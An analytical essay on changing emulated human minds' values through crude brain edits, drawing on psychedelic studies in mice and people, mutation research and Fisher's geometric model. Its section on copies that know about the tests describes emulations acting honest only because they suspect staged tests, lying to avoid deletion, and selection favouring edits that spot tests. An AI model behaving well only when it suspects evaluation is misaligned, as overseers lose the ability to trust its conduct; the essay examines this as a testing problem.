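Bad edits can also hit such a broad target. A severely depressed emulation might accept deletion because it no longer cares what happens to anyone. One emulation might work diligently out of pride in the work and another out of terror of the supervisor, and they would behave very differently once the supervisor left. So the objection still has force where the reasons for the behaviour matter, as with a very powerful emulation, but much less for a firm that deletes its emulated invoice clerks every evening.

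### Edit first, then teach

An owner could also get new content indirectly. The owner would edit a copy of the template so that its connections changed more readily with experience, or so that it was more easily persuaded, then train the copy on the desired values, undo the edit and save the result as a new template. Copies of the new template would inherit the lessons, and undoing the edit might remove some of its side effects. The edit could be crude because the precision would come from the lessons, which could be as detailed as a book.

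An emulation might learn some of its new values from its working life. In the 2016 conversation, Shulman imagined a world with booths that pay people a fixed sum to suffer pain and then erase both the memory and any conditioning. He expected people there to develop moral intuitions in favour of using the booths, along with theories on which unremembered pain doesn't matter. He also thought someone who regularly faced copying and destruction would feel pressure to think differently about identity from someone who had only read about them. An emulation that woke up every morning as a fresh copy would face this pressure constantly, and a more plastic one might change its views sooner.

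The best-known evidence that a drug can make an adult brain teachable again comes from mice. Young mice that spend time with companions on one kind of bedding and time alone on another come to prefer the first kind, but adults mostly don't. The age range in which an animal learns something this readily is called a *critical period*. In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) gave adult male mice one dose of psilocybin, LSD, ketamine or ibogaine. When trained 48 hours later, these mice learned the preference, while mice given saline did not. The same laboratory had already found this with MDMA.

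The mice stayed teachable for two weeks after psilocybin or MDMA, three after LSD, and at least four after ibogaine, while ketamine's effect was gone within a week. Drugs generally kept the mice teachable for longer if their subjective effects last longer in people, which range from an hour or two for ketamine to a day and a half or more for ibogaine.

In slices of brain tissue, the drugs left the ordinary strength of connections in the nucleus accumbens, a reward region, unchanged, but restored oxytocin's ability to weaken them. The drugs did not affect how well mice learned to like a place where they had received cocaine. So the drugs made the mice able to learn to like bedding through company, and the experimenters chose which bedding that would be.

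The owner of an emulation could try more than one setting. In the mice, a drug that mainly blocks one type of serotonin receptor stopped LSD and psilocybin from working, but not MDMA or ketamine. However, Nardou's team found signs that all the drugs reorganised the extracellular matrix, a mesh of molecules around the cells. An emulation that modelled only neurons would leave out this mesh, and the edit might then have nothing to reopen.

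This result may also not be reliable. In Lu, White and colleagues (2025), *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin's effects on mouse behavior*, five laboratories ran the same experiments, each on about 200 mice. Young mice learned the social preference in three of the laboratories, but in those three, none of the groups of adults given psilocybin four days before training learned it. Lu and colleagues used nearly seven times Nardou's dose and one-hour sessions instead of 24-hour ones, and they tested no other psychedelic. But an employer would find it hard to depend on an effect that disappears under such changes.

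In The Transmitter's *Psychedelics research in rodents has a behavior problem*, Jennifer Mitchell, a professor of neurology and psychiatry at the University of California, San Francisco, questions whether such simple tests reveal much about what a psychedelic does. Her doubt would presumably extend to the test that gave the positive result. The article also describes rats that had learned to avoid a digging material because they first encountered it in a drug-induced bad mood. A day after a dose of ketamine or psilocybin, they preferred it to a neutral material. That would be a change in preference without new training, although the team is still validating the method. Clinton Canal, a pharmaceutical scientist at Mercer University, told The Transmitter it is unclear whether people have the same critical period as mice.

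### Psychedelics and what people believe

A psychedelic ceremony may be the closest thing in people to an edit followed by teaching. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before they attended one, then four weeks and six months afterwards. On average, the 122 people in the main comparison moved away from physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. The change was still there after six months.

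The people around them seem to have contributed to these changes. Participants who felt emotionally in step with the group changed more, and the size of this effect depended on how strongly they tended to conform to their peers. Belief in fate also rose, but returned to roughly its starting level after six months. Timmermann's team suggest that people in psychedelic culture talk a lot about spirit worlds and much less about fate, so only belief in spirit worlds got regular reinforcement. If so, participants got their new beliefs from the people around them after the drug loosened their existing ones.

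The survey had no comparison group. Most of the firmest materialists gave up that position, but 37% of the firmest dualists, who hold that mind and matter are separate, also moved to the middle. People selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, with or without a drug. The team also compared psilocybin with the antidepressant escitalopram in 59 people with depression, and beliefs shifted more in the psilocybin group (p = 0.041). The test was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08, which researchers don't usually accept as significant.

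In an earlier survey, Nayak's team had found an even more striking change, with the share of non-believers falling from 36% before a psychedelic experience to 13% after it. But they had advertised it as a survey about changes of belief, which would attract people whose beliefs had changed. The philosopher Chris Letheby, one of Timmermann's co-authors, argued in *Psychedelics, atheism, and naturalism* (2022) that such studies were better evidence of atheists losing their atheism than the critic Wayne Glausser had allowed. For the 2024 study, Nayak and colleagues recruited people without mentioning beliefs and questioned them before and after the experience. Among 657 people, they found little or no change in who was a believer, an agnostic or an atheist. Average agreement with materialism, on the same −3 to 3 scale, went from −1.07 to −1.05.

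These participants took psilocybin in whatever setting they chose, so many may have had no group to pick up beliefs from. Their results would therefore fit the view that the drug changes beliefs only when someone teaches new ones. They fit equally well with the view that Timmermann's result came mostly from who signed up and what they expected. The larger study is better evidence of what the drug does without a programme of persuasion, and it suggests that the drug rarely converts anyone.

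Nayak's team still warn that organisations might use psychedelic therapy to push people into religious or political views. An employer retraining an emulation would be deliberately trying to change its values, and could start again from the saved template each time the retraining failed.

### A common scale

The results so far come in pence per shock, percentages of gamblers and points on questionnaires. To compare them, we can divide each shift by the standard deviation of the same measure among ordinary people:

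shift = (average with the change − average without it) ÷ standard deviation among people

A shift of 0.5 would move an average person to about the 69th percentile.

| Change | What it shifted | Size of shift | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose of citalopram | Aversion to shocking a stranger | 0.5 | One laboratory, 89 people |
| Dopamine agonists in Parkinson's disease | Susceptibility to a compulsion | 0.5 | Doctors didn't assign the drugs at random |
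| Oxytocin spray (2005) | Trust in a stranger | 0.7 | A much larger trial failed to repeat it |
| Brain lesion one standard deviation further along the mapped pattern | Religious fundamentalism | 0.3 | No scores from before the injury |
| Psychedelic ceremony, after six months | Non-physicalist beliefs | 0.3 | No comparison group |

Several of these figures involve assumptions. Patients either have a compulsion or don't, so the table assumes that susceptibility follows a bell curve and that people past a certain point develop one. On that assumption, a 7% rate puts the point 1.48 standard deviations above average and a 17% rate puts it 0.95 above, so the drugs would have moved patients by about 0.5 standard deviations. The oxytocin figure treats the share of men who sent the maximum amount in the same way.

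Timmermann's team report a shift of 0.46 after six months, but they divided by the standard deviation of the changes, not of people's scores. If scores before and after had a correlation of about 0.75, as part of their analysis suggests, the figure on this scale is 0.46 × √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.33. It also comes from people who chose to attend a psychedelic ceremony, who are not very typical.

The largest effect in the table is from the result that held up worst. This often happens with small studies, because only large effects reach significance in them. The other effects would leave an average person well within the range of people alive today. But the scale could hardly show anything else, because it works only for traits on which people already differ. If an edit gave an emulation a devotion that no human has, the change could not be expressed in standard deviations, because people would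 not vary on that trait.

Laboratory tasks also measure values poorly. Scores partly reflect luck, mood and misunderstood instructions, which widen the spread of scores without increasing the average shift. If only half the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people, a true shift of 0.7 would appear as 0.5, so the table may understate some effects. A task can also measure something other than the intended value, as the shock experiment may have done if citalopram makes people more cautious about everything. Behaviour in a task may also not carry over to other settings, since someone who would pay 73p to spare a stranger a mild shock could still be cruel to the people they manage.

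## Why most edits would do harm: the comparison with mutation

Shulman didn't estimate how many altered emulations would be impaired and how many improved, and he had no data from edited brains. But for decades geneticists have introduced random changes into viruses, yeast and worms and recorded how many kill, harm, help or do nothing. Crude edits to an emulation differ from mutations, but both alter a complicated working system blindly, so the genetic results are a reasonable first guide to what the edits would do.

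### What geneticists have counted

An organism's *fitness* is how many descendants it leaves. The most direct way to measure how mutations affect fitness is to make many copies of an organism, give each one a random change, and see how well they reproduce. Researchers did this with vesicular stomatitis virus. Nearly 40% of the single-letter changes were lethal and about 4% were beneficial. The average change cut fitness by about 47%. Similar experiments found that 6% of changes were beneficial in baker's yeast and none were in *E. coli*.

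Such experiments can't detect effects much smaller than 1%, so geneticists study smaller effects by comparing the DNA of related species. Changes to a gene that leave its protein the same build up at roughly the rate at which mutations occur. Changes that alter the protein build up more slowly because natural selection removes the harmful ones. In humans and our closest relatives, they build up less than 30% as fast, which implies that at least 70% of mutations that alter a protein are harmful. The harmful share is at least 84% in fruit flies and 97% in gut bacteria.

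*Estimating the Fitness Effects of New Mutations in the Wild Yeast* applies a related method to sites where any change alters the protein. About 32% of new mutations there were strongly harmful, nearly half were more mildly harmful, and about 20% were effectively neutral. The best-fitting model included no beneficial mutations, whereas the same kind of analysis in fruit flies estimated that 1–2% were beneficial. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a more recent review, reports that the older methods had established that most new mutations are neutral or harmful and few are beneficial, but had trouble determining the exact distribution.

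However, these figures describe changes to working parts. Natural selection seems to preserve only about 5% of the genome in mammals, so most random changes to human DNA probably do nothing that matters. Most of those that do have an effect are harmful. Nobody knows whether a brain is more like the genome of a virus, in which almost every letter is needed, or more like the human genome. The simulated fly's feeding circuit, at least, tolerated some changes.

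Whether a mutation counts as neutral also depends on population size. Selection can remove a slightly harmful mutation from a large population, but in a small one chance determines whether it spreads. Similarly, if a firm's tests can't distinguish a 1% loss of output from a bad day, edits that cause such a loss are neutral as far as the firm can tell, and it will keep some of them.

An experiment on roundworms suggests how much damage a test can miss. Researchers treated worms with a chemical that causes mutations, and estimated that each line received about 200, of which at least 50 would be harmful in the wild. Based on the worms' performance in the laboratory, they estimated only about 2.5 harmful mutations per line, a twentieth as many. Either laboratory life is so easy that most of the damage didn't show, or most of the mutations did too little harm to measure. An emulation that seems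 unharmed after a week of processing invoices could likewise have damage that the work didn't reveal.

### Why large random changes rarely help

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher argued geometrically that small mutations are more likely to help than large ones. He compared an organism to a microscope that is slightly out of focus. A tiny random turn of the knobs has nearly an even chance of sharpening the picture, but a large one will almost certainly blur it further.

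Suppose that an organism has n traits, so that we can treat it as a point in n-dimensional space. The best possible combination of traits is a point at distance d from the organism. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction.

Let c measure how well the step is aimed. It is 1 if the step goes straight towards the best point, −1 if it goes straight away, and 0 if it goes sideways. The rule for the sides of a triangle then gives

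new distance² = d² + r² − 2drc

The mutation helps if the new distance is smaller than d, which happens when c is greater than r/(2d). A sideways step always does harm, because it adds r² to the squared distance.

When there are many traits, almost every random direction is nearly sideways. The value of c then follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, so with 100 traits it is typically about 0.1 in either direction. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore about

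1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. This table uses d = 1 and n = 100.

| Size of step (r) | Chance that it helps | Distance after a typical sideways step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 1.00005 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 1.005 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.12 |
| 1 | Less than one in a million | 1.41 |

A helpful large step brings the organism closer than a helpful small one does, but not by enough to make up for its rarity. In this example, helpful steps of 0.5 gain about two and a half times as much distance as helpful steps of 0.1, but they are 50 times rarer.

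In Fisher's model, large changes are more likely to do harm than small ones, and the crude edits with known effects on people's choices are large. A dose of citalopram changes serotonin signalling throughout the brain, and a stroke can remove millions of neurons. The owner of an emulation could make much smaller edits, such as raising the response to serotonin by 1%, and in Fisher's model nearly half of these would bring the emulation closer to the best combination. But each would do so little that the owner might need thousands of test runs to tell which ones helped.

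The chance of success also depends on the starting point. If the organism begins twice as far from the best combination (d = 2), steps of 0.5 help about 11% of the time instead of 0.6%. The review *Effects of new mutations on fitness* (2014) describes models of this kind, which predict the effects of mutations from how well adapted the organism already is. An experiment with φX174, a virus that infects bacteria, is consistent with this. In lines that had accumulated harmful mutations after repeatedly passing through populations of only three viruses, about 15% of mutations were beneficial, compared with almost none in lines from larger populations.

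For an edited emulation, the best combination of traits is whatever the employer wants, and the template may be far from it. Suppose the scanned person is an excellent bookkeeper who hates being alone, and the employer wants a bookkeeper who will happily work alone for a century. Many edits might move the template closer to that, but they could also spoil the bookkeeping, which was already nearly as good as it could be.

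Fisher's model treats all traits as equally important and all directions as equally likely, which probably isn't true of brains. If most changes lie along sloppy directions, behaviour depends on fewer combinations of settings than a brain has settings, so n in Fisher's formula is smaller. With 10 traits instead of 100, about a fifth of steps of size 0.5 would help. The model also has only one best point, so it can't represent a large step to a different arrangement that works better.

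### Why natural selection hasn't already made the edit

Mutation experiments suggest that helpful changes are rare. There is also an argument that natural selection would already have found the simple ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, turned this argument into the rule that any simple, major enhancement of human intelligence must have been a disadvantage overall in our evolutionary past. He called it Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last.

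If a single genetic change made people much cleverer with no drawbacks, it would arise again and again in a large population. Its carriers would have more surviving children, and eventually everyone would have it. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) calculated in *The Wisdom of Nature* that a mutation that raised fitness by 10% would need only 92 generations, about 2,300 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. Since we don't already have such a mutation, making people much cleverer must either take more than one genetic change or have a drawback.

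The rule does not cover small advantages, because a mutation that raised fitness by 0.1% would need about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread as far. Some slight improvements may therefore still be spreading.

Bostrom and Sandberg turned this reasoning into a question to ask about any proposed enhancement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They compare the human body to the work of a great engineer, and doubt that we can improve on it while we barely understand it. Even repairing it is hard. Doctors try to restore a state that they know works, often with large trials to guide them, yet Bostrom and Sandberg cite estimates that medical treatment causes 2% to 4% of deaths in the United States. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, suggests that moral unease about enhancement may partly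 come from this prudence.

If an edit seems easy to make, it is especially hard to explain why evolution hasn't already made it. Mutations can change how many serotonin transporters a cell makes or how strongly a receptor responds, so natural selection has had plenty of opportunities to adjust neuromodulation. If halving the rate at which the brain clears serotonin made people better at everything, we would probably have inherited that change.

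### Good answers to the question

Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer. The first is that circumstances have changed. Our ancestors had to watch for predators and enemies, so it would have been dangerous for them to concentrate so hard that they noticed nothing else. Office work rewards that kind of concentration, so Bostrom and Sandberg think drugs to improve it are promising. An emulated clerk in a virtual office would need our ancestors' vigilance even less.

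Food is another example. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and in a newborn it uses about 60%. Natural selection would therefore have favored limiting mental effort when food was scarce. An emulation doesn't eat, so its owner could remove any such limit with some extra computing, or perhaps none if the software does the same calculations however active the cells are.

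But a habit may have several purposes. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that sleep seems to do more than save energy, so drugs that reduce it may have worse side effects than a bigger appetite. The owner of a sleepless emulation would no longer have to worry about the energy used by staying awake, but still wouldn't know what else sleep was for.

Their second answer is that natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, which often isn't what people want. They imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. The body could easily have produced a similar chemical, so greater compassion presumably lowered fitness among our ancestors. Compassionate people might have spared enemies who came back to attack them, or given away more than they got in return. Such behaviour might have left them with fewer descendants, but the rest of society might welcome it.

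This second answer is the most useful one for an employer, because natural selection would have weeded out many of the dispositions that an employer might want. Our ancestors would have left few descendants if they had accepted death at the end of each working day, or preferred office work to sex. So Algernon's law is a good reason to doubt that a crude edit will make an emulation much cleverer, but a poor reason to doubt that one could change its values.

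Bostrom and Sandberg warn that if we can't think of any way a change would have reduced fitness, we should suspect that it has an effect we haven't understood, which might be serious. Even if we can think of one, there may have been a second reason we didn't evolve that way. For example, greater compassion might have left our ancestors with fewer descendants because they spared their enemies, but the same chemical change might also have caused seizures.

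They also compare the technician who changes a body for a new purpose to a mediocre mechanic who couldn't design a car but could turn a BMW into a device for collecting rainwater. The comparison works less well for emulations. The mechanic can ruin the engine because nobody needs to drive a rain collector, but an employer who edits a bookkeeper's values still needs the bookkeeper to do the books. Natural selection didn't favor patience with invoices, but it did shape the memory, language and attention that the bookkeeper uses to process them. The employer can change the bookkeeper's values without undoing natural selection's work only if the edit leaves those abilities intact.

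The third answer is that natural selection couldn't produce the change, even though it would have been useful. Cells can't make diamond teeth, for example. Natural selection can also fail to reach a useful change when every small step toward it makes things worse. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix, which can become fatally infected. Smaller appendixes are more prone to infection, so natural selection can't gradually remove the organ, but a surgeon can take it out whole.

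This answer provides some hope for large edits, which look nearly useless under Fisher's model. Suppose that an inhibitory connection makes people anxious when it is strong and reckless when it is weak, and that removing it altogether would force other circuits to take over and work better. An ablation would then produce an improvement that a series of small changes never could. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has found such a connection. Even if some exist, an owner would have to find them among far more connections whose removal only does damage.

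### Where an edit differs from a mutation

An owner can choose which edits to try, whereas mutations are random. The first edits could imitate drugs that millions of people have taken, since doctors already know that most patients tolerate them. Crockett's volunteers, for instance, could still do their task on citalopram. So the share of viable edits on a well-chosen list could be much higher than the share of beneficial mutations in a virus. If the owner instead added random noise to the emulation's parameters, the share of viable edits might be as low as the share of beneficial mutations.

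An owner can also undo or repeat an edit by going back to the template. A harmful mutation stays in a family line until the line dies out, another mutation reverses it, or a descendant inherits the undamaged version from the other parent.

A failed mutation may kill an organism before it can reproduce, but a failed edit only uses some of the owner's computing time. Suppose that one edit in 1,000 succeeds and each test takes a subjective day. Finding one good edit would then take 1,000 days of running time on average, or less than three years. If the owner then copies the successful emulation a million times, the search comes to less than a minute and a half of running time per copy.

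Larger edits also become more worthwhile when failed copies can easily be discarded. In the example with 100 traits, someone who could try only one random step would make the most progress on average with a step of about 0.12. A firm that tests 1,000 copies at once and keeps the best would do better with steps of about 0.32. About 95% of its copies would then be worse than the template, but the best one would close about 5% of the distance, assuming the test correctly identifies it.

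The owner's costs don't include the harm to the copies. If emulations have experiences, the failed copies would include people who were confused or terrified until somebody deleted them. Many crude edits would presumably disturb the emotional regulation that Hanson thought an emulation needed to stay sane.

In some ways, edits look more harmful than mutations. People have two copies of most genes, and the undamaged copy often hides much of the effect of a mutation in the other, but there is no second copy to soften an edit that changes a receptor's strength throughout an emulation. A growing brain also has years to adjust to a mutation, whereas an edit acts on an adult at once. Natural selection has had a very long time to favour bodies that can cope with mutations, but no brain has ever had to cope with an edit.

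### How fragile brains are

One reader of *The Age of Em* took Hanson to argue that evolutionary methods would not improve emulations much. On this account, nearly every change would make a brain worse, because brains are fragile to random changes and we don't understand them well enough to choose good ones. The reader disagreed, because many people function well with damaged or deformed brains, including some who have lost a whole hemisphere, and because electrical stimulation can improve performance on some narrow tasks.

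The book's chapter summaries support only part of this description. Hanson says the set of tweaks is limited because we understand brains poorly, but he assumes that 1,000 tweaks will be useful, so he can't think that every change is harmful. The book has a section called "Fragility", but it is in a chapter about ageing, retirement and death. Later, he expects an initial burst of exploration, after which the range of feasible tweaks grows slowly and perhaps adds little value.

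The same reader later discussed the question with Hanson and reported that Hanson wasn't very confident that evolutionary methods would fail to make emulations more intelligent, but doubted that such improvements would change their society dramatically. That doubt is about how much the tweaks would matter, and it could be right even if brains are quite robust.

Hanson has reasons to think that brains can tolerate some interference. In 1994 he argued that good enough models of brain cells must exist partly because brain states are stable against small disturbances. Emulation depends on this stability, since every emulation is a slightly inaccurate copy of a brain. An emulation that works must therefore tolerate errors about as large as the ones its builders made. It might not tolerate random changes of the same size, however, because the builders may have adjusted some errors to cancel out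 others. Hanson has also suggested that human brains have a lot of spare capacity, and that an owner could probably remove the parts that an emulation doesn't need for its job.

On the other hand, Hanson wrote in 1994 that the brain evolved mostly by leaving its old, complex systems alone and wrapping new ones around them. This would make sense if changes to the old systems were usually disastrous. It also fits his later comparison of brains to old software. He told Smigrodzki in 2016 that programmers do try to make such software young again by reorganising it, but that this is very hard and has only limited success.

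Another reader, in a discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, raised a more serious problem for the claim that brains are resilient. Their resilience, like their ability to correct chemical disturbances, may cover only the kinds of disturbance animals encounter, and an emulation's owner could alter parts of the mind that have no protection. Recovery from strokes is evidence that brains can survive the loss of tissue, but it is little evidence of what would happen if someone altered every potassium channel by a random 5%.

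The three kinds of crude edit differ in how closely they resemble changes that brains undergo naturally. Animals have always suffered head injuries, and some survived to have young, so natural selection has had a chance to prepare brains for something like ablation. Neuromodulator levels vary with hunger, illness and age, and many plants contain chemicals that act on the same receptors, so brains have probably been exposed to moderate shifts as well. Independent random changes to millions of cells at once have a less obvious natural counterpart, though the many small errors that accumulate with age may be one. The simulated lobster circuits also tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the cells' own properties, which suggests that resilience depends heavily on what is changed.

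An emulation is most likely to survive the edits that most resemble an ordinary injury, illness or drug. An owner could begin with those and gradually move to stranger ones. But people have been having strokes and taking drugs for a very long time, so the safest edits are also the least likely to give an emulation values that nobody has seen before.

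## Testing, keeping and combining edits

Because most crude edits would probably do harm, an owner would need a cheap way to find the few that help. Shulman's scheme of editing many copies and keeping the best works as a cycle. A firm that wanted its emulated clerks to be more patient with invoices might go through it like this:

1. Start 1,000 groups of copies from the template, apply a different edit to each group, and leave one more group unedited.
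2. Give every copy the same kind of work for a subjective week.
3. Delete the copies that stop functioning, and compare the patience of the others with that of the unedited group.
4. Apply the winning edit to the original template, save the result as the new template, and begin again.

The firm can rerun any trial from the same starting point, the advantage Hanson pointed out in 1994. If an edited clerk walks out on Wednesday after a rude phone call, the firm can rerun the week without the call, or with the call but without the edit.

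### What identical copies save

People differ from one another in many ways, and these differences make it hard to see a small effect. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the effect the experimenter hopes to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ. To detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the firm would need about 390 people in each group.

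Copies of one template have the same genes, upbringing and memories, so their scores should vary less than people's. Nobody knows how much less. If, for example, luck and the events of the week left a fifth of the variance (σ²) found among people, the firm would need only about 78 copies per group. For a shift of 0.5, about as large as citalopram's effect on aversion to harming a stranger, it would need 13 copies per group instead of 63 people. If half the variance remained, it would need 196 copies per group to detect the smaller shift.

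The firm can save more by pairing each edited copy with an unedited one that receives the same inputs and random numbers. If the scores within a pair had a correlation of 0.5, 39 pairs would be enough. But the two copies will soon say slightly different things to their colleagues and get different replies, so pairing probably helps most in short tests.

### The inflated winner

Suppose ten of the 1,000 edits raise patience by 0.2 standard deviations and the other 990 don't affect it. With 78 copies per group, the firm should detect about eight of the ten. About 25 of the other edits will also appear to raise patience, because 2.5% of edits with no effect will pass the test by luck. So about three quarters of the apparent successes will be useless.

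The top scorer will probably be one of the ten good edits, but its measured gain will be about 0.3 rather than its true 0.2, because the firm picked it partly for how well its copies happened to do that week. Retesting the 33 apparent successes with fresh copies would leave about six good edits and perhaps one useless one, and would give a fairer estimate of each gain.

Repeating a test can't correct an error built into it. If the firm measures patience by counting clerks' complaints, an edit that makes clerks too timid to complain will score well every time.

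### Damage that takes months to appear

Some damage would develop slowly. A brain can take weeks to adjust to a chemical change, and a clerk who handles its first thousand invoices well may break down during its second year. If the cause is in the template's brain, nearly every copy will have the problem, so the firm could find it by running a few copies for several subjective years.

Damage that depends on rare events, such as a bereavement or a humiliating meeting, is much harder to find. If an edit causes a breakdown in 1% of copies per subjective year, the firm must run about 300 copies for a subjective year to have a 95% chance of seeing a breakdown. On hardware that runs emulations at 100 times human speed, this test would take less than four days, but the firm would still pay for 300 subjective years of computing.

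Losses too small for the tests to detect can also add up. If each new template is 1% worse at the work than the last, the template after 50 cycles will be about 40% worse than the original. The firm can detect this by comparing the latest template with the original, which it can still run unchanged.

### Results that depend on the setting

Inbred laboratory mice are the closest mammals to identical copies. *Role of Environment and Experimenter in Reproducibility of Behavioral Studies* describes an experiment in which three laboratories gave mice the same behavioural tests, with the same equipment and carefully standardised conditions. The results still differed between laboratories, and some of the differences between types of mice also varied by laboratory.

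A firm could reproduce its virtual office exactly, so its results would at least be repeatable. But it might learn only what the edit does in that office. It would do better to vary the furniture, the supervisor and the work, even though that would mean testing more copies.

The firm should also vary the number of edited copies that work together. The biologist Richard Lenski's laboratory has been evolving populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* since 1988. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) re-examined five mutations that often appeared early in that experiment and that researchers had considered always beneficial. How much each one helped depended on how common it was in the population. Similarly, an edit that makes a clerk defer to its colleagues might work well for one clerk in a normal office but might leave an office full of such clerks unable to decide anything.

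### Copies that know about the tests

A copy remembers what the template knew about the firm. If that includes the firm's habit of deleting copies that fail, the copy has a good reason to seem patient. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected that emulations might find it hard to trust one another, because they might control their faces more consciously than people do and so hide the usual signs of deception.

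To check emulations' loyalty, Shulman proposed exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Staged situations suit emulations particularly well because no copy remembers the earlier trials, so the firm could offer the same bribe to a thousand copies in a thousand different ways.

But a shrewd copy that finds an unguarded bank account may reason that the firm stages nearly all such opportunities. If it thinks the chance of a test is 99%, it will leave the money alone even if it has no scruples. The firm learns only that the copy is either honest or careful. That may be enough as long as copies can't tell tests from ordinary work, but it is less reassuring about situations the firm can't fake, such as its own bankruptcy, when nobody would be left to run tests.

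Observing the software would help if the firm could interpret what it saw, but a firm that relies on crude edits probably can't. It could record the activity of copies it had asked to lie and look for the same pattern later, though copies that lie to avoid deletion may show a different pattern.

Repeating the cycle could make this problem worse. If one edit makes clerks more honest and another makes them better at recognising a staged situation, both edits will pass the test, and the firm may keep the wrong one.

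### Why good edits may not add up

After a few cycles, the firm will want to combine its best edits. Geneticists have studied the equivalent problem of combining mutations in microbes, where the effect of one mutation often depends on which others are present (*epistasis*).

In *Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation*, Chou, Chiu and colleagues (2011) worked with a bacterium that relied on a chemical pathway from another species to live on methanol. It grew at a third of the normal rate. After 600 generations in the laboratory, eight populations had become 67% fitter on average. The team sequenced the fittest strain, found nine mutations, and divided them into three single mutations and one group of six. They then built all 16 combinations of these four units.

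Each unit raised fitness by 10% to 51% on its own, and each one helped in every combination. But three of the four helped less when the strain was already fitter. The team traced this to a problem that all three reduced. The bacterium made too much of the foreign proteins, which wasted energy and left some cells misshapen.

The team modelled fitness as a benefit minus a cost, which for the original strain was 1.141 − 0.141 = 1. If two mutations each cut the cost to a third, the first lowers it from 0.141 to 0.047, a gain of 0.094. The second lowers it from 0.047 to 0.016, a gain of only 0.031, because less cost remains to cut. This model explained 97% of the variation in fitness between the combinations, compared with 64% for a model in which each mutation had the same proportional effect whichever others were present.

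Something similar could easily happen in an emulation. If an emulated clerk is impatient mainly because it fears falling behind, one edit that dulls the fear may make it much more patient, but a second such edit would add little because little fear would remain.

In *Negative Epistasis Between Beneficial Mutations*, Khan and colleagues (2011) tested combinations of the first five mutations that had spread through an *E. coli* population. The larger the expected benefit of a combination, the further it tended to fall short, although one mutation had the opposite tendency. In *Epistasis between Beneficial Mutations and the Phenotype-to-Fitness Map for a ssDNA Virus*, Rokyta, Joyce and colleagues (2011) combined pairs of beneficial mutations in a virus, and all 18 pairs gave less benefit than the separate effects implied. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory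 budding yeast populations* cites several studies that found the opposite, with beneficial mutations helping more together than expected.

Two good changes can also be bad together. This was rare in Khan's experiment and absent from Chou's, but *Mapping the Fitness Landscape of Gene Expression Uncovers the Cause of Antagonism* (Chou, Delaney and colleagues, 2014) reports it for mutations that changed enzyme levels in the same species of bacterium. The mutations with the largest individual benefits, which a firm would most want to put together, combined worst.

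*Patterns of Fitness and Gene Expression Epistasis Generated by Beneficial Mutations* mentions one possible explanation, which is that two changes in the same direction can overshoot the best value. Suppose that the template's patience is 50 and the ideal for the job is 60. One edit raises it to 62 and another to 63, so either is a clear improvement. Together they raise it to 75, which is further from the ideal than the template was, and the clerk may now be so patient that it doesn't report a supplier for billing the firm twice.

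The firm can't test every combination of edits. Twenty good edits can form more than a million combinations, and testing each on 78 copies would take about 82 million copies. The firm could instead apply the best edit, retest the other 19 on the new template, apply the best of those, and so on. This takes at most 190 tests, but it would miss two edits that help only when applied together.

Newer work suggests interactions may be fairly predictable. Udekwu and Marx (2026), in *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, discuss a study of evolved yeast strains whose growth in other environments was fairly easy to predict, apparently because their mutations affected only a few underlying traits. If edits to an emulation likewise acted through a few traits, such as caution and energy, the firm could measure those traits and estimate the effects of most combinations without running them. But all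 of these experiments measured how fast microbes grow, which is much simpler than a person's values.

A heavily edited template may also become less tolerant of mistakes. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* cites work in which harmful mutations do more damage in fitter organisms. So the firm shouldn't assume that an edit that did little harm to the original template will do little harm to the latest one.

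### Moving an edit to another emulation

When animals breed, their offspring can inherit one useful mutation from the mother and another from the father. Copies don't breed, so two lineages can't combine their good edits this way. But the firm has a record of each edit and can apply it to another lineage, much as a programmer applies a patch.

Edits are easier to transfer than what a copy has learned, because someone can write them down as a short list of changes. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that when copies adapt to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that has everything they learned.

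A patch should usually fit any copy of the person it was made for, since every copy began with the same neurons. Whether it fits other people depends on the edit. "Multiply the strength of this type of dopamine receptor by 1.2" means the same thing in any brain. "Silence this region" is less exact, because the borders of regions vary. A random seed that changes trillions of connections would not reproduce the edit in another person's brain, because the connections don't correspond.

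A patch that fits another emulation may still not have the same effect there, since Shulman expected only some edits to work in unrelated emulations. Results from microbes are fairly encouraging. In *Benefit of transferred mutations is better predicted by the fitness of recipients*, Wang, Diaz Arenas and colleagues (2016) moved beneficial mutations into other strains of *E. coli*. The benefit depended less on how closely related the strains were than on how fit the recipient already was, and fitter recipients gained less. If edits behave the same way, a patch could work in a stranger's emulation, but the best workers would gain the least from it.

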